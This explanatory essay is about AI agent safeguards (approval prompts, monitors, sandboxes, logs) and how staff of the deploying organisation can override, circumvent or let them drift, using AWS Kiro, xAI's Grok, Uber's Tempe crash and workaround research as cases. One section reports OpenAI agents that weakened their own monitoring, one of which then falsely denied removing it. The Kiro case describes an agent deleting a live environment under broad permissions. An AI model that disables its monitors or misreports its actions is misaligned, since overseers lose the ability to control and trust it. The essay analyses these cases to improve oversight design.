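# Designing AI oversight that holds up against the deploying organisation's own staff

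## Who runs an AI agent and what its safeguards are

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Organisations deploy agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. They build safeguards into each deployment, meaning any part of it that limits, checks, records or stops what the agent does. Much AI safety research is about whether such safeguards would hold against the agent. A separate question is whether they hold against the organisation's own staff, since the people a safeguard constrains can usually also change it. For example, an employee who finds an approval step slow may be able to switch it off.

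*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the vendors' documentation for four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code) and the controls that the code-hosting site GitHub applies to their output. It identifies fifteen mechanisms that hold work back until a check has taken place. According to the vendors' own descriptions, thirteen of these are mechanisms that customers can turn on or off, or may get permission to bypass. The two exceptions are narrow. GitHub's agent cannot approve or merge a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that it wrote itself, though GitHub elsewhere describes a way for a user to have an agent session do the merging. Devin asks for approval before it puts software live on its own hosting service, a feature that is off for enterprise customers. Because the study relies on documentation, it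 shows what teams could switch off but does not measure how many do.

### What an agent is made of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. It divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the program that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and it can also contain the points at which the agent stops for approval. The scaffold adds particular tools, memory and services. The harness and scaffold are ordinary software, and whoever runs them can edit them. If a developer deletes an approval step from the harness, the model is unchanged, and training it well does not restore the step.

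A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent reads the claim and the policy, works out what the insurer owes and pays it. It makes payments of up to 5,000 euros on its own. Someone other than the claims handler in charge of the case has to approve larger payments. A separate program, the monitor, flags payments and refusals that do not fit the policy terms. A log records every action and approval. The insurer has approved one model and one set of instructions for the job. The model runs on its provider's servers, and everything else runs on the insurer's.

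Reid and colleagues mention an insurer's claims pipeline as a case in which one organisation controls every agent and can govern the whole system unilaterally. The insurer can therefore remove safeguards as well as impose them. Their framework doesn't cover such removal, because it excludes failures in which a human principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, breaks the agreed governance.

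### From the provider to the policyholder

The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. It trains the model, decides which versions are available, and can alter or withdraw a version for all customers at once. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ordering the chain of command.

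The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, in this case the insurer. It chooses the provider, the agent's tasks and the safeguards. The EU AI Act defines "deployer" and "provider" a little differently. Under its *Article 3*, a deployer is a body "using an AI system under its authority", while "provider" also covers an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that built a claims agent around a bought model might therefore be both. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's obligations, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

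The legal definition treats the deployer as one actor, but control is divided among several people in the organisation. An administrator grants accounts and permissions, sets the rules that apply to every machine, and controls where logs are stored and for how long. At the insurer, the administrator also decides whose account counts as a "second person". A developer writes the instructions, connects the tools and maintains the harness, in which the 5,000-euro threshold may be a single line. A user, such as the claims handler, gives the agent its tasks and answers its prompts. Managers may have no access to the software, but they set targets and give orders to people who do.

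These roles overlap. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop is both user and developer, and often the laptop's administrator.

The last party in the chain is the affected outsider, here the policyholder. Policyholders cannot change the insurer's settings and normally cannot see them. They contribute only the claim and its documents, which the agent reads.

### The safeguards and where they run

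| Safeguard | What it does | Where it usually runs | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Fix which tools, data and systems the agent can use | Deployer's servers, or a settings file on a laptop | Administrator; on a laptop, often the user |
| Approval prompts | Stop the agent until a person agrees | In the harness, on a server or a laptop | Developer or administrator; often the user |
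| Sandbox | Confines the agent to certain files and network connections | The machine on which the agent acts | Whoever administers that machine |
| Automated monitor | Reads planned or completed actions and blocks or flags them | Provider's or deployer's servers | Whichever of the two runs it |
| Log | Records requests, actions and approvals | Deployer's or provider's servers, sometimes first a laptop | Administrator |
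| Instructions | State in plain text what the agent may do | Deployer's servers or a laptop, from which they go to the model | Developer; on a laptop, the user |
| Trained-in refusals | Make the model decline certain requests | In the model itself | Provider |

Refusals are the hardest of these for staff to reach. Providers write down how they want a model to behave and use the text in training; Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe Anthropic's document as one that directly shapes the behaviour of its Claude models. Neither a claims handler nor an administrator can edit the result while the model runs on the provider's servers. (An organisation that downloads a model and hosts it can retrain it.)

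This protection is still partial. OpenAI concedes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", its own document of this kind (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). It also deliberately leaves much of the described behaviour adjustable. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), only the Spec itself can issue instructions at the highest level, while users can explicitly override the principles at their own level and guidelines are weak defaults. And no provider trains a model on one insurer's 5,000-euro limit, so the deployer has to write such a rule itself and can also delete it.

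The easiest place to put a safeguard is in the agent's instructions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, says instructions are useful as a first layer of guidance. But the model also reads other text as it works, and hostile text, which could arrive in a letter attached to a claim, can make it act as if the normal rules do not apply. Instructions can also be lost by accident. Farrag and Saber, citing the documentation for Claude Code, report that a boundary a user has stated in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session.

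*Designing for Doubt* argues for putting checks in the software that runs the agent, outside the model, where manipulated text cannot reach them. An organisation can set these checks by policy, with strict checks for risky work and lighter ones for routine work. This clearly improves protection against the agent but helps much less against staff, since anyone who can edit the policy can loosen the checks.

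Permissions are one such external check. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes what an AI system can technically access from what it is authorised to do there. For example, the claims agent might have a connection to the payment system but lack permission to make payments. Some permissions weaken every other safeguard. The *Playbook* warns that an agent permitted to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge.

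*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the safeguards on OpenAI's own use of its coding agent Codex, for which it is both provider and deployer. A sandbox determines where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session, and an automated reviewer can approve low-risk requests without asking anyone. Network rules allow expected destinations, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Logs can record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network traffic that the rules allowed or denied. OpenAI's administrators enforce some of these settings as "requirements", which users cannot override. In OpenAI's sample files, the permitted sandbox modes and the network rules are requirements. The log settings are in the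 general configuration file, which OpenAI does not say is protected from user overrides.

Claude Code has a similar split, with settings ranked in five levels. Managed settings from the organisation come first, followed by options a user types when starting a session, then local, project and user settings. When a developer answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the program stores that choice on the developer's machine. Teams can share a settings file, but Anthropic notes that each teammate can still override it. Managed settings are meant to be out of the developer's reach. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings* page, lower levels cannot override them, except in a few cases where a stricter lower-level setting still applies. However, the quickest way to deliver managed settings is a file on each machine, and their strength then depends on who has administrator rights there.

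Automated monitors shift some of this power back towards the provider. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and also examines five commercial agents. It found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails. The survey treats this as a shortcoming, but an employer who wants a check that employees cannot switch off may see it as an advantage. The employer would then be relying on the provider's judgement of what is risky.

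### Configuration

A deployment's configuration is the model, instructions, tools, permissions, monitors, logs and approval rules actually in force. A policy document describes what the configuration should be. If the insurer's handbook sets a limit of 5,000 euros but the server is set to 50,000, the configured limit is 50,000. Swapping the approved model for a cheaper one also changes the configuration, even if every other setting stays the same.

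A single configuration file may not show which rules are in force. Claude Code, for example, merges permission rules from its different levels instead of letting the highest level replace the rest. Documentation does not always state the defaults either. Farrag and Saber found that vendors state the default position for only six of the fifteen compelling mechanisms, and the researchers had to infer the other nine. Some rules also exempt certain people. GitHub's branch protection, which can require approvals before anyone merges code, does not restrict administrators by default.

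Changing a configuration is part of normal work. A change that weakens a safeguard is an override if someone with authority permits, limits and records it, and circumvention if it is made without that authority.

### Four adversaries

Security engineers judge a safeguard by the adversary it has to withstand. An adversary has a capability and a motive, which can be quite innocent. For a deployed agent, there are four adversaries to consider, in increasing order of power.

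A user in a hurry has an ordinary account and too many cases. The claims handler at the insurer might split a payment of 8,000 euros into two of 4,000, or ask a colleague to approve a batch without reading it. Approval prompts do little to prevent this. Farrag and Saber observe that one GitHub control requires a click but no evidence of judgement, so a person can pass it without reading. Technical limits work better because this user cannot alter the server. The insurer could, for instance, apply the threshold to the total paid on a claim.

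A developer or administrator with full rights to the server can raise the threshold, stop the monitor, replace the instructions, delete log entries, or create a second account and act as their own "second person". Sometimes the documentation itself recommends exempting a blocked agent. For example, when a GitHub rule prevents the Copilot agent from creating or updating pull requests, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of those who may bypass the rule. The usual defence is separation of duties, which Reid and colleagues describe as ensuring that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action.

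That defence assumes that the two people are independent, and a manager who profits from the change can undermine that independence without touching a computer. Suppose the insurer's head of claims earns a bonus for cases closed per week, and so asks the developer to raise the threshold, tells the administrator that the change is urgent and chooses an approver who never refuses. Every step would then have a proper signature, and even a complete and accurate log may show only authorised changes.

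An organisation that acts together to deceive outsiders is the most powerful of the four adversaries. The insurer might refuse valid claims to save money and silence the monitor that flags the refusals. Its staff could show an inspector the approved configuration while a different one handles real claims, and write a log to match. A second approver does not help if they take part in the deception. Evidence has to come from something the insurer does not control, such as the provider's own records or attestation (a signed statement from hardware or a trusted service about which software is running).

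## When switching off a safeguard counts as circumvention

Suppose the insurer's claims agent pays out 9,000 euros without anyone's approval, although payments above 5,000 are meant to require it. There are at least five possible explanations. Management may have raised the limit permanently after its usual review, which is an authorised change. It may have raised the limit only for storm claims, for three days after a storm, and logged the decision, which is an override. A developer with a backlog may have raised it without asking anyone, which is circumvention. A software update may have reset the limit to a factory value, which is a misconfiguration, a setting that differs from what the organisation intended although nobody meant to weaken anything. Or managers may have exempted one type of claim after another, each for a sensible reason, until few payments still needed approval. This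 is drift, the gradual weakening of safeguards through many small changes that nobody decided on as a whole.

Circumvention means disabling, weakening or avoiding a safeguard without the authority to do so. It includes the claims handler splitting payments to stay under the limit, even though the limit itself stays in place. It doesn't require a bad motive, so a developer who raises the limit without authority has still circumvented it, even if they did so to help waiting policyholders.

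### Four tests

The most important test is whether the person who switched off the safeguard had the authority to do so. Having access does not give someone that authority. The developer can edit the file that holds the limit, but the insurer may have reserved the decision to change it for the head of claims. The other tests are whether anyone recorded the change, whether it was limited in time and scope, and whether the people relying on the safeguard were told.

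The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already includes a version of the override, called "audited override of access control mechanisms", in its catalogue of security controls. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, the organisation defines in advance the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it, and the system generates audit records. The guidance gives a threat to human life as an example of when an organisation might need one.

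The control includes no expiry time and no requirement to notify others, though both matter in practice. For example, the insurer's fraud team might check small payments lightly because it believes a person approves all the large ones. If the limit rises and nobody tells the team, a fraudulent claim for 9,000 euros could pass both checks.

| | Authority | Record | Limits | People relying on it told? |
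|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised change | Yes | Yes | Stays until someone changes it again | Yes |
| Override | Yes, for stated conditions | Yes, for each use | Fixed time and scope | Yes |
| Circumvention | No | Sometimes, in an automatic log | Whatever the person chooses | Rarely |
| Misconfiguration | Nobody decided to weaken the safeguard | Perhaps, but nobody has noticed | Lasts until someone finds it | No |
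| Drift | Often for each step, never for the total | Of the steps only | None on the total | Perhaps of single steps |

A case can move from one row to another. If the storm override runs past its third day because everyone forgot about it, it becomes a misconfiguration. If a manager notices and leaves it running to save work, the manager is circumventing the limit, because the authority covered only three days. If permission to override depends on logging each use, an unlogged use also falls outside the permission. An employee who unknowingly has too much access has done nothing wrong, but if they discover the error and use it to skip an approval, they have circumvented that approval.

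### An agent with its engineer's permissions

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was interrupted while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times and Amazon give different accounts of the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's account, which rests on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required.

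Amazon blamed "user error", namely misconfigured access controls. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected" (a role is a set of permissions that an account can take on). According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

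Several employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in a separate disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

On Amazon's account, the December event was a misconfiguration. Its phrase "broader than expected" implies that the company had intended the role to be narrower, and neither Amazon nor the Financial Times suggests that the engineer widened it or knew that it was too wide. The Financial Times account leaves room for two other explanations. The missing approval was an authorised change if AWS had decided to let engineers and their agents change live systems without a second approval, and drift if the exemption had grown team by team. Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that review had not been mandatory for all such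 access before. That fits either of the other explanations better than it fits a single faulty role.

Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do. Amazon has not said whether the default was in force that day. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Turning the approval prompts off would have been circumvention only if an AWS rule required them. Engadget adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Such a target gives staff a reason to use the agent, but it does not show that anyone broke a rule.

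Outsiders who want to classify an incident depend on the organisation's own account of it, and that account can change. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where it was due to come up. The deletion may have corrected a mistake.

### A change that avoided review

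The Grok case is simpler, at least by the company's account. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke internal policy and that its code review process, in which colleagues check a change before it takes effect, "was circumvented".

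This meets the definition because an employee changed the instructions without going through the review, which was the safeguard. It also fails the test of notice because nearly two days passed between the change and the company's explanation (Newsday, 2025).

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier change of this kind at xAI. In February, an employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to co-founder Igor Babuschkin, the employee thought the change would help and did not ask anyone for confirmation. Users, who could see Grok's instructions, pointed out the new line, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working. It let users detect the change, but it didn't stop one employee from making it. Whether the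 February change was circumvention depends on whether xAI required confirmation at the time, which Babuschkin's remarks imply but do not establish.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders comment on them, but it does not prove that Grok is running the published version. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that a line xAI blamed for another incident that July was missing from the published history.

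The weakness in this case is that almost all the evidence comes from xAI. The company did not name the employee or explain how the change got past review. An organisation has a reason to call an embarrassing change unauthorised, because that puts the blame on one person. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know who was authorised to change the instructions before the incident and who approved this change.

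### Brakes switched off by design

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and a human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two separate restrictions on emergency braking.

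The factory equipment on Uber's Volvo included forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, and Volvo had enabled Uber to design the car that way. The companies said that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them.

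The other restriction was in Uber's own software. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second the system checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the second began. Afterwards, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within the limit; otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as the limit allowed just to make a crash less severe.

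In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for the next second. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement with its own braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

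Switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking was an authorised change rather than circumvention, despite its consequences. Uber made the decision openly with the manufacturer, and it told investigators that every system required by federal safety standards remained in operation. The change applied whenever the car drove itself, so it was not an override either. It was still a poor change, because the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. The technical conflict was also solvable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority, and the two systems then ran together.

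Other protections had been weakening as well. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and that the change let it run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Each decision made the remaining safeguards more important. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its safety manager was also its head of operations and lacked experience in safety management. These steps were larger than those in most cases of drift, but they fit the definition because Uber had a reason for each and the NTSB found no adequate assessment of their combined risk.

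The operator committed the clearest circumvention in Tempe. Uber relied on her as the main protection in an emergency and forbade operators to use their phones while driving. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Uber also had some warning, having caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. An employee's circumvention of a safeguard therefore does not settle how much responsibility belongs to the organisation that designed it.

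### When the agent does it

In the cases discussed so far, a person decided to weaken the safeguard. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its own agents made that decision, both during internal coding tasks, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in both incidents the agent considered whether it should preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

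As far as OpenAI's account shows, the people who gave the instructions asked for ordinary work and did not circumvent anything. They may not have had the authority to switch off monitoring, in which case they could not have given that authority to an agent.

The agents weakened a safeguard without authority, so their actions meet the definition of circumvention. An agent's authority comes from whoever assigns the task, and an instruction to do one thing does not authorise everything that would make it easier. The definition does not cover motive or blame. OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which a model keeps pursuing its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to excuse because it deprived the user of the chance to restore the monitor.

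The process did not circumvent anything either, but it let agents alter the monitoring meant to cover them. That access was a misconfiguration if OpenAI had meant to prevent it, and a design decision if OpenAI had knowingly accepted the risk. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable, which it can do without knowing why they did it.

If an employee told the agent to remove the monitor, however, the employee would be circumventing the safeguard and using the agent as a tool. An intermediate case is an employee who says "do whatever it takes to finish" and hopes that the agent will clear the obstacles. The technical trace may look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the original instruction and any later exchange in which the agent mentioned the safeguard. The investigator also needs evidence of what the employee did on learning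 of the change, because an employee who finds out and leaves the monitor off has adopted the agent's decision.

### Whether an owner can circumvent its own safeguard

One could object that the term "circumvention" shouldn't apply to deployers at all. The insurer paid for its approval step, runs it on its own servers and may have had no obligation to install it. On this view, if the insurer later removes the step, it has only changed its mind about its own property.

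This is correct for some safeguards. If the 5,000-euro limit exists only to protect the insurer's money, the insurer may abolish it. But the objection applies to the organisation, not to each employee. A developer who raises the limit without permission is still circumventing it, just as xAI's ownership of Grok did not entitle every employee to rewrite its instructions.

An organisation also lacks the authority to switch off a safeguard alone when the safeguard protects someone else and the organisation has promised to keep it. A landlord owns the lock on a tenant's door but cannot simply remove it, because the lock protects the tenant and the lease promises a secure home. The promise may come from a law, a contract or a public statement. Suppose the insurer has agreed with its regulator that a person will review every refusal the agent proposes. If the board then voted to drop the review,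 minuted the decision and informed all staff, the change would pass every internal test, but the board would still lack the authority to make it alone. After xAI told the public that employees could not change Grok's instructions without review, an undisclosed exemption for senior staff would have broken that commitment even if its leadership had approved it.

Calling this circumvention, and not just a broken promise, is useful because it prompts an investigator to ask whether the organisation was free to make the change, as well as whether the right manager signed it. Without that first question, any deployer could turn a circumvention into an authorised change by having someone senior enough approve it.

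The hardest cases are safeguards that protect outsiders but nobody has promised to maintain. Volvo's automatic braking protected pedestrians in Tempe, who had no say in whether it was on. Arizona required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so Uber did not have to submit one, and the state had no process for verifying the statements it did receive. Uber was therefore free to switch the braking off, and the definition of circumvention does not cover that decision, however dangerous it was. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit. A company that had to name its braking safeguards in such a plan could no longer drop them on its own authority.

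## Why staff work around controls that slow them down

A claims handler who splits a payment to stay under the insurer's 5,000-euro limit may be helping a fraudster, or may just have forty cases to close before the weekend. Usable-security research, which studies how people deal with security rules and tools in practice, has found that many people who break the rules are trying to do their jobs, and often care about security too.

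### Passwords and the compliance budget

In the 1990s, security specialists often blamed carelessness when users chose weak passwords and rarely changed them. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) challenged that explanation. Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

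Half the respondents to Adams and Sasse's survey said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. Interviewees blamed rules such as having to choose a new password every month. Forced changes are meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but Adams and Sasse concluded that these changes made the organisation less secure overall, because people chose simpler passwords and disclosed them more often.

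Staff also ignored rules that didn't fit the way they worked. The technology company issued individual passwords for work that teams did together, and employees shared them. At the construction firm, where staff could see the threats to security, they took very good care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse warned that people who have to get around one pointless rule come to think less of the others, so the habit spreads.

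In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) modelled how employees weigh the burdens and benefits of complying. They argued that an organisation should manage its employees' willingness to comply as it would manage money, because that willingness can limit how well its security works. The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, which draw on the model, list burdens such as mental effort, delay and having to restart a task. The burden an employee perceives matters more than the measurable burden, and it adds up across tasks.

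The insurer's claims handler might accept a two-minute approval on its own but not after a password reset, a compulsory training course and ten other approvals. The handler might then skip the two-minute approval even though it is the most important of these demands. A new safeguard can therefore weaken an older one, and the insurer would miss this if it assessed each safeguard separately.

### Shadow security

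*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses 118 interviews with staff at a large multinational company. The participants worked in the US or the UK, in departments such as customer service, finance and IT. In each interview, which lasted about 50 minutes, they were asked about the company's security policies but not pressed to admit breaking them.

All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Yet 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their main task, and 43 had responded with practices the company did not prescribe. One had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension to get it past the company's filter. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts because new ones took so long to set up. One new team member waited about four months for access and left shortly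 after receiving it.

Many of these people replaced the official safeguard with one of their own, a practice Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security. For example, one employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker than following the policy, then deleted them afterwards, but admitted that this wasn't perfect. Staff may not understand the risks, so such measures can also create a false sense of security.

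The participants were volunteers from a single company, and people explaining why they broke a rule have a reason to blame the rule. The figures also count how many people mentioned a practice, not how often it happened. Studies of hospitals and factories help because they don't rely only on rule-breakers' own accounts.

### Nurses and barcodes

Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband so that the system can check the patient, medicine, dose, route and time. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses attached patients' barcodes to computer carts, and some carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines on one cart. Scanning a patient's barcode on a cart can produce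 a valid record even if nobody has checked the patient's identity.

Fifteen types of workaround show how varied the behaviour is, but not how common. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* examines individual doses, using data gathered in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The data came from disguised observation, in which the people being watched do not know its real purpose, so the study did not depend on nurses to report their own workarounds.

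Later research describes similar behaviour with other equipment. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, nurses memorised the patient's details and left the computer in the corridor instead of taking it to the bedside. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* describes nurses who skipped the wristband check because it took time. It also includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. That workaround is more worrying because it removes the evidence managers need to notice a problem.

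### Machine guards

Factory machines have guards to keep people away from moving parts. Many guards have an interlock, which stops the machine from running while the guard is open. Workers can defeat an interlock by, for example, unscrewing the part that signals that the guard is closed and leaving it in the switch.

*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports two surveys from a study that HVBG, then the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, ran between 2003 and 2005. In one, 940 safety experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily defeated another 23 percent. The combined figure of 37 percent is an average of the experts' estimates, not a count of devices.

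The other survey examined 202 actual cases, which inspectors recorded with help from the machines' operators. It showed that some machines could not run in certain modes unless someone defeated a guard. This supports the interview studies, because inspectors have less reason than operators to excuse the practice. However, poor design was only part of the explanation, because operators also rated the added danger lower than inspectors did and often faced no consequences.

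DGUV, the federation's successor, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their estimate that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, 10 percent permanently and 17.2 percent for particular tasks. Most respondents believed that the practice had declined. The overall estimate was lower than the earlier 37 percent, but the later survey covered many more industries. Its estimate for wood and metal companies, the sector HVBG had studied, was 39.6 percent, which gives little sign of progress there.

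Workers seem to defeat safeguards more often when the safeguards get in their way. In the later survey, 45.4 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards. Only 14.9 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches through a beam. Workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance. Respondents most often said that people defeated safeguards to troubleshoot the machine (63.3 percent), followed by setting it up (52.1 percent) and repairing it (51.1 percent). In all three tasks, workers often need to see or adjust moving parts that a guard hides.

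### What managers do

Managers often know about workarounds. In DGUV's survey, 50.7 percent of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard, and 16.9 percent could rule it out. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. They reported accidents from defeated safeguards at 36.8 percent of the tolerant companies and 17.9 percent of the others.

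DGUV takes these differences as a sign of managers' "huge influence", which is plausible, but a correlation can't prove it. Small companies had both more tolerant managers and more defeated safeguards than large ones, so part of the difference may come from something else about small companies, such as less attention to the problem when buying machines.

In the office study, Kirlappos and colleagues describe line managers as complicit in workarounds because, like their staff, they value productivity more than security. Twenty-nine participants said that their managers decided who could access data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one set rules based on personal judgement.

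Both studies show that an employee may have a manager's tacit approval for a workaround. If the insurer's head of claims knows about split payments and says nothing, the claims handler could reasonably expect no trouble, even though the head of claims has not authorised them. Neither study shows whether managers circumvent safeguards more often than other staff, because DGUV asked what superiors knew about, and three interviews are too few for a comparison.

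### Assessing the incentive in advance

Under the machinery standard ISO 14119, designers should consider, before anyone uses a machine, why people might defeat its interlocks. DGUV's research institute, IFA, developed the assessment method that the standard includes. IFA's *A new app* (2018) and the page for its current tool, *MaSeM*, explain how the method works.

The assessor must know the machine well. They list its modes of operation, its protective devices and every task people do in the area each device protects. For each task, they ask whether the chosen mode permits it and whether a worker can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the machine is not safe, regardless of the other results.

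The assessor also rates what a worker would gain by defeating the device, such as faster production or a better view. The poster *Stop manipulation*, which the safety-equipment maker Pilz based on the standard, uses the ratings none, minor and substantial. Even a minor benefit counts as an incentive.

The same method works for the insurer's rule that a second person must approve payments above 5,000 euros. The tasks and ratings below are hypothetical.

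| Task | Permitted? | Possible with the approval rule on? | Benefit of avoiding the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an ordinary claim of 8,000 euros on a weekday | Yes | Yes | Minor: saves a few minutes |
| Pay hundreds of large claims in the week after a storm | Yes | Not before the payment deadline | Substantial: clears the backlog |
| Pay for a family's emergency accommodation on a Sunday | Yes | No, because no approver is on duty | Substantial: the family has somewhere to sleep |
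| Test a new version of the agent on old claims | Yes | Only with a test mode that makes no real payments | Substantial: tests run without interruption |

The storm and Sunday payments fail the assessment outright. The insurer wants its staff to make them but gives them no permitted way to do so in time, so it should expect workarounds even from conscientious employees. It could put an approver on call at weekends and define an override for storms. Testing also fails if there is no test mode, because a developer would have to switch the rule off and might forget to switch it back on before the agent handles real claims.

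Ordinary weekday claims pass, but staff still have a small incentive to work around the approval. The insurer could reduce that incentive by showing the approver the claim, the policy terms and the agent's calculation on one screen. Removing the approval would save more time but also remove the protection it provides.

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends that manufacturers take three kinds of measure against people bypassing safeguards: remove the incentive, make bypassing harder, and detect it when it happens. It also recommends involving operators when checking for incentives. The insurer should likewise ask its claims handlers about these incentives, because they know which cases cause trouble. To detect bypassing, it could alert someone outside the claims department whenever the limit changes.

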